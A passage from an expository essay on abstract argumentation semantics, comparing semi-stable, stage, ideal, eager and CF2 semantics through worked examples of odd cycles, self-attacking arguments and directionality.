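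Crash resistance does not guarantee non-interference. Their counterexample is Pollock's OSCAR, which is crash resistant but fails non-interference. The earlier example of the train and the two confessions suggests how this can happen. The weather and the timetable have no basic sentences in common, but the four-step argument mentions both and so connects them in the graph. If a graph includes arguments like x, a semantics can prevent unconnected parts of the graph from affecting each other and still let one subject affect an unrelated one.

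Neither requirement helps an argument that a self-attacker actually attacks. If someone in a meeting declares that nothing said there can be believed, the declaration attacks Tom's cost estimate as well as itself, so its effect on the estimate does not count as interference. Preferred semantics still leaves the estimate undecided. Baroni and Giacomin report that Dung himself considered such cases a problem for preferred semantics, and some later rules ignore attacks from self-attacking arguments.

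### Is an odd cycle a mistake?

One could argue that this damage is useful, because an odd cycle shows that somebody has made a mistake. This is reasonable in constraint solving, where a programmer writes rules whose stable models are the solutions to a problem such as a timetable or a puzzle. If the problem has no solution, the program should not return one. Caminada and colleagues point out that the lack of an extension is then an advantage.

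Programmers can use odd cycles on purpose. The rule "p if X and not p" does nothing if X is false, but if X is true it becomes "p if not p", which has no solution, so the rule excludes every solution in which X holds. The self-attacker in the museum tie has the same effect as a constraint that b must win, although nobody in that dispute wanted such a constraint.

Treating every odd cycle as an error loses the whole output, however small the error is. Caminada and colleagues observe that stable semantics assumes a complete and correct model of the problem, and that a flawed model may give us no outcome where we would have preferred an imperfect one. A hospital, for example, would want to know about the worthless file but would also want the allergy warning.

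For testimony, the error view is much less plausible. If Jones, Smith and Robertson really did accuse one another in a ring, a graph without the ring would be the inaccurate one. Someone may well have erred, but it was a witness and not the person drawing the graph, and the judge still has to decide what to believe. (An odd cycle can also come from a misread transcript, which is worth checking before anything else.)

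The meaning of the attacks in the cycle also matters. Arisaka and Dauphin, in *Abstractly Interpreting Argumentation Frameworks for Sharpening Extensions* (2018), point out that arguments in a cycle may be contraries without being contradictories. Of two contradictories, such as "the museum is open" and "the museum is shut", exactly one is true. Contraries, such as "it was burning hot all day" and "it poured all day", cannot both be true but can both be false, as on a mild, dry day.

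If neighbours in an odd cycle, such as a ring of three, were all contradictories, true and false would have to alternate around it, which is impossible. At least two neighbours must therefore both be false, which is not paradoxical if the attacks are between contraries. Jones, Smith and Robertson may all be unreliable. The liar sentence, by contrast, is a real paradox because it would have to be its own contradictory.

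Arisaka and Dauphin use the content of arguments to decide which to accept when some attack one another in a ring. In their main example, three directors argue that their company should focus on its organisation, its market performance or its economic conduct, and their arguments form such a ring. All three arguments also attack a fourth director's proposal to let the company go bankrupt, which in turn attacks a fifth director's argument that the company needs a billion dollars in revenue this year. Preferred semantics leaves all five arguments undecided. But the first three directors all want the company to grow, so we can replace their arguments with a more general one, that the company should focus on growth. Nothing attacks this argument, so we can accept it, reject bankruptcy and accept the revenue target without choosing among the original three.

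Someone has to supply the method with a hierarchy that shows which claims are more general versions of which. The general argument must not cover every argument in the dispute, and we may not merge an argument with itself, since that would make every self-attack disappear. In another of their examples, the method merges only two members of a ring of three, which leaves an ordinary tie between two arguments. They conclude that the right semantics depends on what the arguments are about as well as on the shape of the graph.

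I think the boardroom example is convincing mainly because all three rivals oppose bankruptcy. The method can also let a merged argument keep an attack that only one of its members made, which is harder to defend in the witness example, where only Ben accuses Dan. If we merged the three accusations into "at least one of these witnesses is unreliable", the result would be true but would give us no reason to doubt Dan.

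## Can a verdict be found by leaving as little as possible undecided?

Arisaka and Dauphin's method needs someone who knows what the arguments are about. If we have only the graph, we can instead relax stable semantics. A stable extension leaves no argument undecided, which is impossible on some graphs, so we could leave as little undecided as possible. The result depends heavily on whether we still require a defence for every argument we accept.

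### Range and two ways to maximise it

The range of a set of arguments is the set together with everything it attacks. If we accept the set, we reject the arguments it attacks, so the range contains every argument whose status we have decided. In a chain where a attacks b and b attacks c, the range of {a} is {a, b}, and the range of {a, c} is the whole chain. A stable extension is a conflict-free set whose range is the whole graph.

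In 1996, Verheij, in *Two Approaches to Dialectical Argumentation*, used range to define two new kinds of extension:

- A semi-stable extension is a complete extension with maximal range. (A complete extension is an admissible set that contains everything it defends.)
- A stage extension is a conflict-free set with maximal range.

The name "semi-stable" for the first kind comes from Martin Caminada, who rediscovered it independently of Verheij in 2006, as Baroni and colleagues recount.

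A range is maximal if no other set of the same kind has a larger range that contains it. Ranges are compared by inclusion rather than by size, so one semi-stable extension can leave two arguments undecided while another leaves only one, provided that the argument left undecided by the second is not among the two left undecided by the first.

Every semi-stable extension is also preferred. If adding members to an admissible set gives another admissible set, the range grows too, because the larger set is conflict-free and so the old members do not attack the new ones. An admissible set with maximal range therefore cannot be enlarged and remain admissible. To find the semi-stable extensions by hand, we can list the preferred extensions and keep those with maximal range.

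### Existence, and agreement with stable semantics

Every finite graph has both a semi-stable extension and a stage extension. To find a semi-stable extension, we can start with the grounded extension, which is complete, and move to another complete extension whenever one has a larger range. The range grows with each move and the graph is finite, so we eventually reach a semi-stable extension. If we start with the empty set and move between conflict-free sets in the same way, we reach a stage extension.

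An infinite graph may have no extension that leaves as little as possible undecided. Verheij gives an infinite sequence of arguments in which each one attacks all the earlier ones. Any two of them conflict, so a conflict-free set has at most one member, and a later member always has a larger range, so there is no stage extension. The empty set is still semi-stable because it is the only admissible set. Other infinite graphs have no semi-stable extension either. Suppose the arguments in the sequence all attack one another, and the nth also attacks the first n of an infinite row of self-attackers. Each argument in the sequence can then defend itself, but the next one always has a larger range. Actual debates are finite, so neither problem arises in them.

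If a graph has any stable extensions, they are exactly its semi-stable extensions and its stage extensions. A stable extension is complete and its range is the whole graph, which is the largest range possible, so it meets both definitions. Any other semi-stable or stage extension must then also have the whole graph as its range, and a conflict-free set with that range is stable.

Caminada and colleagues note that we can therefore test whether a graph has a stable extension by computing a single semi-stable one. If that extension leaves any argument undecided, the graph has no stable extension. Otherwise, all its semi-stable extensions are stable. The same test works with a stage extension. In a finite graph without odd cycles, preferred and stable extensions coincide, so all four rules agree.

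### The test graphs

| Graph | Stable | Semi-stable | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mutual rebuttal | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} |
| 2. Three-cycle with a target | none | only the empty set | {a, d}, {b} and {c, d} |
| 3. Self-attacker with a target | none | only the empty set | {t} |
| 4. Tie with an added self-attacker | {b} | {b} | {b} |

In the three-cycle with a target, Anna accuses Ben, Ben accuses Carla and Dan, and Carla accuses Anna. The empty set is the only admissible set, so it is also the only semi-stable extension. The conflict-free sets are the empty set, the four single testimonies, {a, d} and {c, d}. Three of them have maximal range:

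- {a, d} has the range {a, b, d}. We believe Anna and Dan, disbelieve Ben and leave Carla undecided.
- {b} has the range {b, c, d}. We believe Ben, disbelieve Carla and Dan, and leave Anna undecided.
- {c, d} has the range {a, c, d}. We believe Carla and Dan, disbelieve Anna and leave Ben undecided.

Dan's testimony is therefore credulously but not sceptically accepted. Dvořák and Gaggl, in *Stage Semantics and the SCC-recursive Schema for Argumentation Semantics*, compare the same graph with a ring of four witnesses. With four witnesses, stage semantics gives two extensions, and Dan's testimony is in one of them, so its status is unchanged. Under semi-stable semantics, adding the fourth witness changes Dan's testimony from undecided to credulously accepted.

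In the self-attacker with a target, s is the remark that nothing said in the meeting can be believed, and t is Tom's cost estimate. The only conflict-free sets are the empty set and {t}. {t} has the larger range, so it is the only stage extension and Tom's estimate is accepted. The estimate is still undecided under semi-stable semantics, because {t} is not admissible.

### What happens to defence

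Semi-stable semantics keeps Dung's requirement that an extension defend its members against every attack. It differs from preferred semantics only in sometimes excluding some of the preferred extensions, so when the only preferred extension is empty, it too accepts no arguments.

Under stage semantics, an extension has to defend its members only against arguments within its own range, which Verheij describes as the arguments that have been "taken into account". He was interested in the process of arguing, where people bring up arguments one at a time and an argument may be defeated and later reinstated. In a ring of three accusations, we can take any two into account together, but not all three.

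We can also find stage extensions by deleting arguments until the rest have a stable extension, without deleting more than we need to. If we delete Carla's testimony from the second test graph, a attacks b and b attacks d, so the stable extension is {a, d}. Deleting Anna's leaves b attacking c and d, which gives {b}. Deleting Ben's leaves c attacking a and nothing attacking d, which gives {c, d}. This works for any graph because a conflict-free set attacks every other argument in its range, so it is a stable extension of that part of the graph.

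Caminada and colleagues compare the two rules to two ways of handling an inconsistent database. Stage semantics resembles taking the largest consistent parts of the database and seeing what follows from them. Semi-stable semantics resembles changing the logic so that we can use the whole database despite its contradictions. Under semi-stable semantics, an undecided argument stays in the dispute and can keep others undecided, as s keeps t undecided.

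Dvořák and Gaggl think that dropping defence makes sense when the arguments are options and an attack only means that two options are incompatible. If three plans for an evening exclude one another in a ring, we would rather choose one than stay at home because none of them can be defended. Testimony is a harder case, because if Carla accuses Anna and we have not decided whether to believe Carla, it seems premature to believe Anna.

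Accepting some of the arguments in a lone odd cycle also means leaving out an argument that the extension defends. If we accept a and reject b, we have dealt with the only attack on c, but we cannot accept c because it attacks a. Dvořák and Gaggl prove that no rule that accepts some of the arguments in such a cycle can avoid this problem.

### A self-defeating remark that settles a tie

In the fourth test graph, the sign on the museum door (a) and the museum's website (b) contradict each other. The website also attacks s, the self-defeating remark that the museum is shut and all advice about visiting it today should be ignored. The range of {a} is {a, b}, and the range of {b} is {a, b, s}. So {b} is the only semi-stable or stage extension, which means accepting the website over the sign.

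This is the main objection to semi-stable semantics, and it applies equally to stage semantics. The website wins only because it contradicts the remark. But the remark gives us no reason to doubt the sign, because nobody can accept it and it attacks neither side.

A second self-attacking argument can restore the tie. Suppose someone else says that the museum is open today, so all advice about visiting it today, including this advice, should be ignored (r). This remark attacks itself, and the sign contradicts it, so a attacks r. The range of {a} is now {a, b, r} and the range of {b} is {a, b, s}. Neither range contains the other, so {a} and {b} are both semi-stable and stage extensions. The tie would remain even if the website contradicted ten other self-attacking remarks and the sign contradicted only r, because a larger range breaks the tie only if it contains the smaller one.

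*On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics* (Baroni and Giacomin, 2007) proposed general criteria for judging semantics. This example violates one of them, directionality, which roughly requires that an argument's status depend only on the arguments that attack it, directly or through a chain of attacks.

The formal version uses unattacked sets. A set U is unattacked if no argument outside U attacks a member of U, though its members may attack one another. A semantics is directional if, for every graph and every unattacked set U, we get the same extensions in two cases:

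1. We evaluate U on its own.
2. We evaluate the whole graph and keep only the part of each extension that lies in U.

In the museum dispute, {a, b} is an unattacked set. Evaluated on its own, it has the extensions {a} and {b} under both rules, but only {b} remains when we evaluate the whole graph. Preferred semantics passes the test here because it gives {a} and {b} in both cases.

Caminada and colleagues defend semi-stable semantics by appealing to backward compatibility, the requirement that a replacement for stable semantics change the results only where no stable extension exists. Their reason is that stable semantics is the accepted standard in fields such as logic programming. The museum dispute has a stable extension, {b}, so a backward-compatible rule must return exactly that. They criticise preferred semantics for failing this requirement on a similar graph, in which a ring of three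 arguments replaces the self-attacker.

No rule can be both directional and backward compatible with stable semantics. Stable semantics gives {a} and {b} for the tie alone but only {b} once we add s, so any rule that agrees with it on both graphs violates directionality. Van der Torre and Vesic (2017), in *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, compare choosing a semantics to choosing a voting rule, where we first decide which properties the application needs. Backward compatibility is probably more important than directionality in a scheduling problem, since s may be a constraint the programmer added on purpose. It is hardly an advantage in a dispute about opening hours when the stable verdict is itself the problem.

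Another possible reason for the verdict, though it seems a weak one, is that the website's supporters have an answer to s, while the sign's supporters have to leave it open. Verheij's definitions reflect a similar idea, that we should take as many arguments into account as possible. Answering a serious objection would count in the website's favour, but we already know that s cannot be accepted, whichever side is right.

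A better defence is that the damage is limited. Under both rules, one dispute cannot affect the verdict on an unconnected one, because we can maximise the range in each separately. Semi-stable semantics also limits the damage within a single dispute. Every semi-stable extension contains the grounded extension. Every semi-stable extension is also a preferred extension, so any argument in all preferred extensions is in all semi-stable ones.

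Caminada and colleagues also prove that an argument is in at least one semi-stable extension if it belongs to an admissible set and no admissible set attacks it. To see why, let x be such an argument and, among the admissible sets that contain x, choose one with the largest possible range. An admissible set with a still larger range would have x in its range. It could not attack x, so it would have to contain x, which contradicts our choice. An incoherent remark can therefore exclude the sign only because the website already provided a defensible case against it. This still matters a great deal in a debate, where a judge finds it hard to decide between two defensible positions.

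### Leaving out an argument that nothing attacks

The same remark can do more damage under stage semantics. Suppose there is no sign, but everyone agrees that the website's opening-hours page dates from last year. Let a now be this objection to the website's claim, b. The claim does not rebut the objection, so a attacks b but b does not attack a. In addition, b attacks s, and s attacks itself.

We should surely accept a and reject b. Semi-stable semantics gives this verdict because every complete extension contains the unattacked arguments. Under stage semantics, {a} is an extension with the range {a, b}, but {b} is another, with the range {b, s}. The first leaves s undecided and the second leaves a undecided, but both ranges count as maximal because neither contains the other. Stage semantics therefore allows us to believe the website and disregard the undisputed fact that it is out of date.

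This too violates directionality. Nothing attacks a, so {a} is an unattacked set, and on its own it has the single extension {a}. In the whole graph, one stage extension contains a and the other does not, so a is no longer sceptically accepted. The self-defeating remark has cast doubt on a, even though it does not attack a and lies two attacks downstream of it.

Caminada and colleagues see no good reason for leaving argument a out of any extension, and they note that the other mainstream semantics accept all unattacked arguments. Baroni and colleagues call the behaviour "rather hard to justify". It is a more serious fault than the one in the museum tie, where the website at least contradicted the sign.

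Caminada and colleagues have a second objection to stage semantics, which concerns arguments with logical content. Suppose two people have each said that they will come in a car with one free seat:

- There is one seat, so Omar and Petra are not both coming (e).
- Omar said he would come, so he is coming (o).
- Petra said she would come, so she is coming (p).
- Omar is coming and there is one seat, so Petra is not coming (q).
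- Petra is coming and there is one seat, so Omar is not coming (r).

In the systems that Caminada and colleagues discuss, one argument attacks another by contradicting a step that is open to challenge. So q attacks p and r, which both rely on Petra coming. Similarly, r attacks o and q, which both rely on Omar coming. Nothing attacks e, because the number of seats is not open to challenge. The set {e, o, p} is conflict-free, even though its conclusions are that Omar and Petra are both coming and that they are not both coming.

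This does no harm yet, because {e, o, q} has a larger range that covers all five arguments. Suppose we add two self-attackers, one that only o attacks and one that only p attacks. A conflict-free set must contain o and p to have both self-attackers in its range, and this rules out q and r. No conflict-free set then has a larger range than {e, o, p}, so this inconsistent set becomes a stage extension.

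Admissibility prevents this. To defend p against q, the set would need r, which attacks o. Caminada and colleagues show that this holds generally in systems of this kind, as long as the undisputed information is consistent. If some accepted arguments had contradictory conclusions, we could combine all but one of them into an argument against the remaining one. An admissible set would have to attack this new argument. But every step in it that is open to challenge comes from an argument in the set, so the set would have to attack itself.

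Supporters of stage semantics can answer the problem of inconsistency by pointing out that Verheij treats arguments as having no internal structure. Caminada and colleagues agree that his rule works well in that setting, where there are no logical contradictions. This helps less when the arguments come from a real debate, since their claims can contradict one another even when the graph doesn't show it.

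Leaving out an unattacked argument is harder to defend. Each stage extension does show what we would conclude if we had not taken certain arguments into account, and {b} is what we would conclude if nobody had mentioned the date of the page. But somebody did mention it, and a judge should not set aside an undisputed objection to make room for an incoherent remark. Dvořák and Gaggl accept the criticism and repair the rule by applying it to one strongly connected component at a time, in the direction of the attacks. This makes {a} the only extension here and restores the tie between the sign and the website.

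## Can there be one cautious verdict that still accepts more than the grounded one?

Two extensions that contradict each other are of little use to a judge who has to announce one result. There is always exactly one grounded extension, but it is empty whenever every argument has an attacker. Caminada, in *Comparing Two Unique Extension Semantics for Formal Argumentation*, mentions the common objection that grounded semantics is too sceptical. We could instead accept the arguments that all the preferred extensions share, but that set may not defend all its members against attack.

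Suppose one neighbour says that the man next door has moved to Bath (a), and another says that he has moved to York (b). These reports contradict each other, so a and b attack each other. Both are more recent than an old directory that lists him next door (c), so both also attack c. We assume that the house is empty and conclude that we can play the drums tonight (d). The directory contradicts this assumption, so c attacks d, but d does not attack c because our conclusion has no bearing on the directory. The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, and their intersection is {d}. This set is not admissible, because c attacks d and {d} contains neither a nor b, the only arguments that attack c.

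In 2007, Dung, Paolo Mancarella and Francesca Toni proposed keeping only the largest portion of the common part that can defend itself. An ideal set is an admissible set contained in every preferred extension, and the ideal extension is the largest ideal set. It is empty in the drums example.

Baroni and colleagues explain the idea with a meeting at which every preferred extension has a supporter. The participants first accept or reject only the arguments they all agree on. They then withdraw any judgement they cannot justify, and repeat this until the remaining judgements are defensible. Here everyone accepts d and rejects c, but they disagree about a and b. Without accepting a or b, they cannot justify rejecting c, and once they withdraw that judgement, they can no longer justify accepting d.

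At least one neighbour is wrong, and if both are, the directory may be correct. That is a reason to leave out d, even though the house is empty if either neighbour is right. The result changes if we have our own evidence that the house is empty, such as boarded-up windows. Then d attacks c in return, so {d} is admissible and the ideal extension is {d}, although the grounded extension is still empty.

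### Why there is only one ideal extension

The union of any two ideal sets is also an ideal set. Every graph has at least one preferred extension, which contains both sets and is conflict-free, so their union is conflict-free too. The union also defends all its members, since each set defends its own, and it lies inside every preferred extension, since both sets do. There cannot be two different largest ideal sets, because their union would be a larger one.

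The grounded extension is an ideal set because it is admissible and every preferred extension contains it. The ideal extension therefore contains the grounded extension.

Caminada also shows that the ideal extension is complete. If the ideal extension defends an argument x, then every preferred extension defends x and so contains x. Adding x to it gives another ideal set, so x was already in the ideal extension. A finite graph without even cycles has only one complete extension, so the ideal extension can be larger than the grounded one only if the graph contains an even cycle.

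### A test that does not need the preferred extensions

Dunne (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics*, proves that a set S is ideal exactly if it meets two conditions:

1. S is admissible.
2. No admissible set contains an attacker of S.

An ideal set S meets the second condition because any admissible set containing an attacker of S would be part of some preferred extension, which could not also contain S. Conversely, suppose S meets both conditions, and let R be any preferred extension. The second condition ensures that no member of R attacks S. If S attacked R, then R would have to attack S to defend itself, so S does not attack R either. The union of S and R is therefore admissible. Since R is as large as possible, it must contain S.

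We can therefore find the ideal extension by hand. We first list the arguments that belong to at least one admissible set, and cross out any that have an attacker on the list. We then repeatedly remove any argument that the remaining ones do not defend. In the drums example, the first list is a, b and d. We cross out a and b because they attack each other, and then remove d because no remaining argument attacks c.

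Making the first list is the hard part, but we can check each argument independently of the others. Dunne shows that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, finding the whole ideal extension is easier than deciding whether a single argument belongs to every preferred extension. Nofal, Atkinson and Dunne (2019), in *On checking skeptical and ideal admissibility in abstract argumentation frameworks*, implemented checks for both kinds of acceptance and evaluated them on a widely used benchmark.

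### When an incoherent attacker loses

Ideal semantics can accept an argument that grounded semantics does not when the argument answers an attacker that also attacks itself. Suppose someone says again that nothing said in this meeting can be believed (s). Tom replies that last year's cost estimates all came from such meetings and proved accurate (a). His reply attacks s, and s attacks both his reply and itself, since both were said in the meeting.

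The grounded extension is empty because both arguments have an attacker. The only admissible sets are the empty set and {a}, so {a} is the only preferred extension and also the ideal extension. If we add Tom's new cost estimate (t), which s attacks as well, the ideal extension becomes {a, t}, because Tom's reply defends his estimate.

Without the reply, the example is again a self-attacker with a target, and the estimate is undecided. No admissible set contains s, because s attacks itself, so {t} meets Dunne's second condition. But {t} fails the first, because nothing else attacks s and t is left undefended. Ideal semantics accepts the target of a self-attacker only if an admissible set attacks the self-attacker.

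The other test graphs also have empty ideal extensions. The eager extension in the table is the largest admissible set contained in every semi-stable extension.

| Graph | Ideal | Eager | Why the ideal extension is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mutual rebuttal | empty | empty | {a} and {b} are admissible, but each attacks the other |
| 2. Three-cycle with a target | empty | empty | only the empty set is admissible |
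| 3. Self-attacker with a target | empty | empty | only the empty set is admissible |
| 4. Tie with an added self-attacker | empty | {b} | {a} and {b} are admissible, but each attacks the other |

### Eager semantics

Caminada proposed eager semantics as a single verdict that accepts still more. Every semi-stable extension is preferred, so any set inside every preferred extension is also inside every semi-stable one. The eager extension therefore contains the ideal extension, which contains the grounded one. Baroni and colleagues knew of no single-extension semantics that accepts more than eager semantics.

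The uniqueness proof is the same as for the ideal extension, with semi-stable extensions in place of preferred ones. It requires at least one semi-stable extension, which every finite graph has. If an infinite graph has none, every admissible set trivially meets the definition, and there may be several maximal ones.

The museum tie with an added self-attacker shows the drawback of accepting more. Of the two tied arguments, only b, the website's argument, attacks the self-defeating remark s, so semi-stable semantics keeps only {b}. The eager extension is therefore also {b}. In Caminada's own example, a ring of three arguments replaces s, and b attacks one of them. The eager extension contains b and the ring member that b defends. The ideal extension is empty in both examples.

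Eager semantics violates directionality, since the remark changes the verdict on two arguments that it does not attack. Ideal semantics satisfies directionality because we can check Dunne's conditions for a set using only the arguments from which a chain of attacks leads to it. No such chain leads from s to the sign or the website. I would therefore prefer the ideal verdict in a dispute about opening hours.

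Eager semantics has another drawback when we build arguments from rules and assumptions. It can give different results depending on whether we evaluate the arguments or the sets of assumptions behind them. Caminada, Sá and colleagues show this for both semi-stable and eager semantics. *A generalised framework for dispute derivations in assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2013) reports that the two methods agree under ideal semantics.

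### Settling ideal acceptance by discussion

We can also decide whether an argument x is in the ideal extension by holding a discussion. Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* describes a procedure with two phases. The first is a game in which a proponent defends x and a questioner tries to lead the proponent into a contradiction, much as Socrates does in Plato's dialogues.

1. The proponent claims to have a defensible position that accepts x.
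2. The questioner picks an attacker of any argument the proponent has accepted so far, and asks why the proponent rejects it. The questioner may not ask about the same argument twice.
3. The proponent answers by accepting an argument that attacks the one in question. The same answer may serve for several questions.
4. They repeat the second and third steps. The questioner wins if the proponent has no answer or has to both accept and reject the same argument. The proponent wins if the questioner runs out of questions.
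5. If the proponent wins, the second phase begins. For each argument the proponent rejected, they play a new game to see whether anyone can defend it. If nobody can defend any of them, x is in the ideal extension.

The procedure follows Dunne's two conditions. If the proponent wins the first phase, the accepted arguments form an admissible set. The second phase then checks whether any admissible set contains one of their attackers. If one does, the proponent may still succeed by answering differently in the first phase, because x can belong to several admissible sets.

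To defend his cost estimate, Tom first accepts t. When the questioner asks about s, Tom accepts his reply a, which attacks s. Only s attacks a, and the questioner has already asked about s, so Tom wins the first phase. In the second phase, anyone who accepts s must reject all its attackers, including s itself, which is a contradiction. The estimate is therefore in the ideal extension.

In the museum tie, the website's argument, b, passes the first phase in the same way, since it attacks its only attacker. But in the second phase someone can defend the sign just as easily, so b is not in the ideal extension.

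Toni presents such disputes as trees. Below each of the proponent's arguments, the tree lists all its attackers, and below each attacker, one proponent argument that attacks it. The tree is admissible if no argument appears on both sides. An admissible tree is ideal if none of the opponent's arguments has an admissible tree of its own. A tree for the grounded extension must be finite. The tree for Tom's reply is an endless branch that alternates between a and s, so it meets the conditions for ideal acceptance but not for grounded acceptance. The discussion game avoids the endless branch by not letting the questioner repeat a question.

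### Does an empty verdict say too little?

Ideal semantics accepts nothing in any of the four test graphs, exactly like grounded semantics. Baroni and colleagues describe an empty verdict on a mutual attack as an explicit abstention, but the main complaint about such verdicts is that abstaining this often is not much help. Ideal semantics also gives the same empty verdict for a mutual attack, which has two defensible positions, and a three-argument attack cycle, which has none. Reporting the preferred extensions as well would show this difference, but the result would no longer be a single verdict.

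Any single verdict on a tie other than abstaining would be arbitrary. If we swap a and b in the mutual rebuttal, the graph stays the same. A rule that depends only on the graph and returns one set must therefore accept both arguments or neither, and it cannot accept both because they conflict. The same reasoning applies to an isolated ring of three accusers. A directional rule must also leave the museum tie undecided after we add the self-defeating remark, because the remark attacks neither side. Van der Torre and Vesic suggest grounded or ideal semantics for applications that must exclude multiple extensions, and in these cases abstaining seems to me a drawback worth accepting.

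This defence does not cover the targets, because no symmetry forces us to leave Dan's testimony or Tom's unanswered estimate undecided. Caution is still reasonable in Dan's case, since Ben, who accuses him, may be telling the truth. It is much harder to justify in Tom's case, because nobody can consistently accept the remark against his estimate. Leaving the estimate undecided also gives the person who made the remark part of what they wanted, and that may be enough for a debater who expects to lose.

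## Can odd and even cycles be treated alike?

Rules that require defence, such as preferred semantics, can give different verdicts for a ring of three witnesses and a ring of four. Baroni and Giacomin think the number of witnesses should not matter. In 2003 they proposed a rule called CF2, which drops the requirement of defence between arguments in the same cycle.

Gaggl and Woltran (2013), in *The cf2 argumentation semantics revisited*, give another reason for wanting such a rule. When three agents disagree in a ring and other arguments depend on whom we side with, we may want to side with at least one agent, but preferred semantics does not allow this.

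### Choosing one component at a time

A simple way to treat all cycles alike would be to accept any maximal conflict-free set, also called a naive set, to which we cannot add another argument without creating a conflict. A mutual attack between a and b has two naive sets, {a} and {b}, and a ring of three arguments has {a}, {b} and {c}.

Accepting any naive set gives the wrong result when there is no cycle. In the phone bill example, a (the clinic mixed up the files) attacks b (Mary has a speech disorder), and b attacks c (her bill is large). The naive sets are {a, c} and {b}, so we could believe that Mary has the disorder even though nobody disputes the mix-up. Whether a set is conflict-free does not depend on the direction of the attacks, but here the direction determines which arguments we should accept.

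Baroni and Giacomin therefore use naive sets only inside strongly connected components, the largest groups in which a chain of attacks leads from each argument to every other. An argument in no cycle with others forms a component by itself. Components cannot attack one another in a circle, because they would then be a single component, so we can always order them so that attacks between components run only forwards.

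CF2 uses this order as follows:

1. Divide the graph into its strongly connected components.
2. Take a component that no other component attacks, choose a maximal conflict-free subset of it, and accept the arguments in that subset.
3. Delete the whole component, along with every argument in later components that an accepted argument attacks.
4. Divide what is left into components again, and repeat until no arguments remain.

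Each way of making the choices gives one CF2 extension.

Dividing the remaining arguments into components again in the last step is essential. For example, when the camera recording (e) discredits Anna's testimony (a) in the ring of three, we accept e and delete a. Ben's testimony (b) still attacks Carla's (c), but nothing attacks b. The two are no longer in a cycle, so each is now its own component. We accept b and delete c, which gives the same extension as Dung's rules, {e, b}. If we had kept treating b and c as one component, we could have chosen {c} and believed Carla over an accuser whom nothing now contradicts.

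The same rule has a compact recursive definition. A set S is a CF2 extension of a graph in either of two cases:

- The graph has a single component, and S is a maximal conflict-free set.
- The graph has several components, and for each component C, the part of S inside C is a CF2 extension of what remains of C after we delete everything that S attacks from outside C.

Gaggl and Woltran work through a larger example. In it, a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Argument b also attacks d and e, d attacks f, and e and f attack each other. A ring of four starts at f, where f attacks g, g attacks h, h attacks i, and i attacks f. The components are {a, b, c}, {d} and {e, f, g, h, i}.

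If we choose a, then d remains and we accept it, which deletes f. Without f, the last component splits into smaller components, so we accept e and g, delete h, and accept i. This gives the extension {a, d, e, g, i}. Choosing c instead of a gives {c, d, e, g, i}. Choosing b deletes d and e but leaves the ring of four intact, which gives {b, f, h} and {b, g, i}. The only preferred extension is {g, i}. If a fourth agent joins the first ring, there are three preferred extensions, which are then exactly the CF2 extensions.

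### A family of rules

Baroni, Giacomin and Guida (2005), in *SCC-recursiveness*, turned this procedure into a general scheme. To define a particular semantics, we specify which arguments to accept in a graph with only one component, and the scheme extends that choice to every other graph. They showed that Dung's admissibility-based rules also fit the scheme.

Rules that require defence need more information from the earlier components. An argument that survives deletion is defended if accepted arguments attack all its outside attackers, and exposed if some outside attacker is neither accepted nor attacked by an accepted argument. Under grounded semantics, for example, we accept an argument only if it is alone in its component, does not attack itself and is defended.

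Baroni and Giacomin tried four new choices for a single component:

- Under AD1, we accept a preferred extension of the component if all its arguments are defended, and nothing if any of them is exposed.
- Under AD2, we do the same, but the set we accept must also contain every attacker of its attackers.
- Under CF1, we accept a maximal conflict-free set of the defended arguments.
- Under CF2, we accept a maximal conflict-free set of all the surviving arguments, whether they are defended or exposed.

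AD1 and AD2 still require defence, and all their extensions are complete in Dung's sense. AD1 is enough to fix the dispute about the shop, where Greta wins under preferred semantics only because Dan's accuser belongs to an odd ring. Dan and Greta contradict each other, so they form one component, and because Dan's testimony is exposed to the accuser's attack, AD1 accepts neither of them.

AD2 deals with a cycle that shares a component with other arguments. Suppose Anna accuses Ben, Ben accuses Carla, and Carla accuses Anna, while Carla and Greta accuse each other. The only preferred extension contains Anna's and Greta's testimonies, because Greta's accusation against Carla defends them both. If the ring had four members, no testimony would be in every preferred extension. AD2 rules out the extension containing Anna's and Greta's testimonies because it lacks the testimony of Ben, who also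 accuses Carla.

| Graph | AD1 and AD2 | CF1 | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mutual rebuttal | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} |
| 2. Three-cycle with a target | only the empty set | {a, d}, {b} and {c} | {a, d}, {b} and {c, d} |
| 3. Self-attacker with a target | only the empty set | only the empty set | {t} |
| 4. Tie with an added self-attacker | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} |

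In the three-cycle with a target, CF2 starts with the cycle. Choosing Anna or Carla keeps Dan's testimony (d), and choosing Ben deletes it. CF1 differs only when we choose Carla. Ben's testimony is then neither accepted nor attacked by an accepted argument, so Dan's testimony, which it attacks, stays undecided.

In the self-attacker with a target, the remark that nothing said in the meeting can be believed (s) forms its own component. Its only conflict-free subset is empty, so we accept nothing from it and do not delete Tom's estimate (t). We then accept t under CF2, but under CF1 t is exposed and stays undecided. Baroni and Giacomin considered CF2 the most satisfactory of the four rules, mainly because it is the only one that lets us accept the target of a self-attacker.

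In the tie with an added self-attacker, the sign (a) and the website (b) form the first component, and the incoherent remark (s) forms the second. We choose between a and b before considering s. Choosing b deletes s, and choosing a leaves s in place, but we cannot accept s in either case. Both choices give an extension, so s does not break the tie here, although it does under semi-stable and stage semantics.

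CF2 also settles the boardroom dispute without using the content of the directors' arguments. Whichever of the three rival directors' arguments we choose, we delete the proposal to go bankrupt and accept the revenue target, so the target is sceptically accepted. Arisaka and Dauphin reach the same verdict by merging the three arguments into one about growth.

However, the two methods reject bankruptcy for different reasons. The merged argument gives a positive case against it. Under CF2, we reject it because we assume that one of the three directors is right, though all three could be wrong. Preferred semantics makes the same assumption about two contradictory reports that attack each other, though both may be false, so this objection to CF2 applies equally to preferred semantics on even cycles.

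### What follows from the order of the components

In a finite graph, every component has at least one maximal conflict-free set, so CF2 always gives an extension. It accepts at least one argument unless all the arguments attack themselves. If it accepted nothing, no argument would be deleted by attack, so CF2 would have to accept at least one argument from any component containing an argument that does not attack itself, which is a contradiction.

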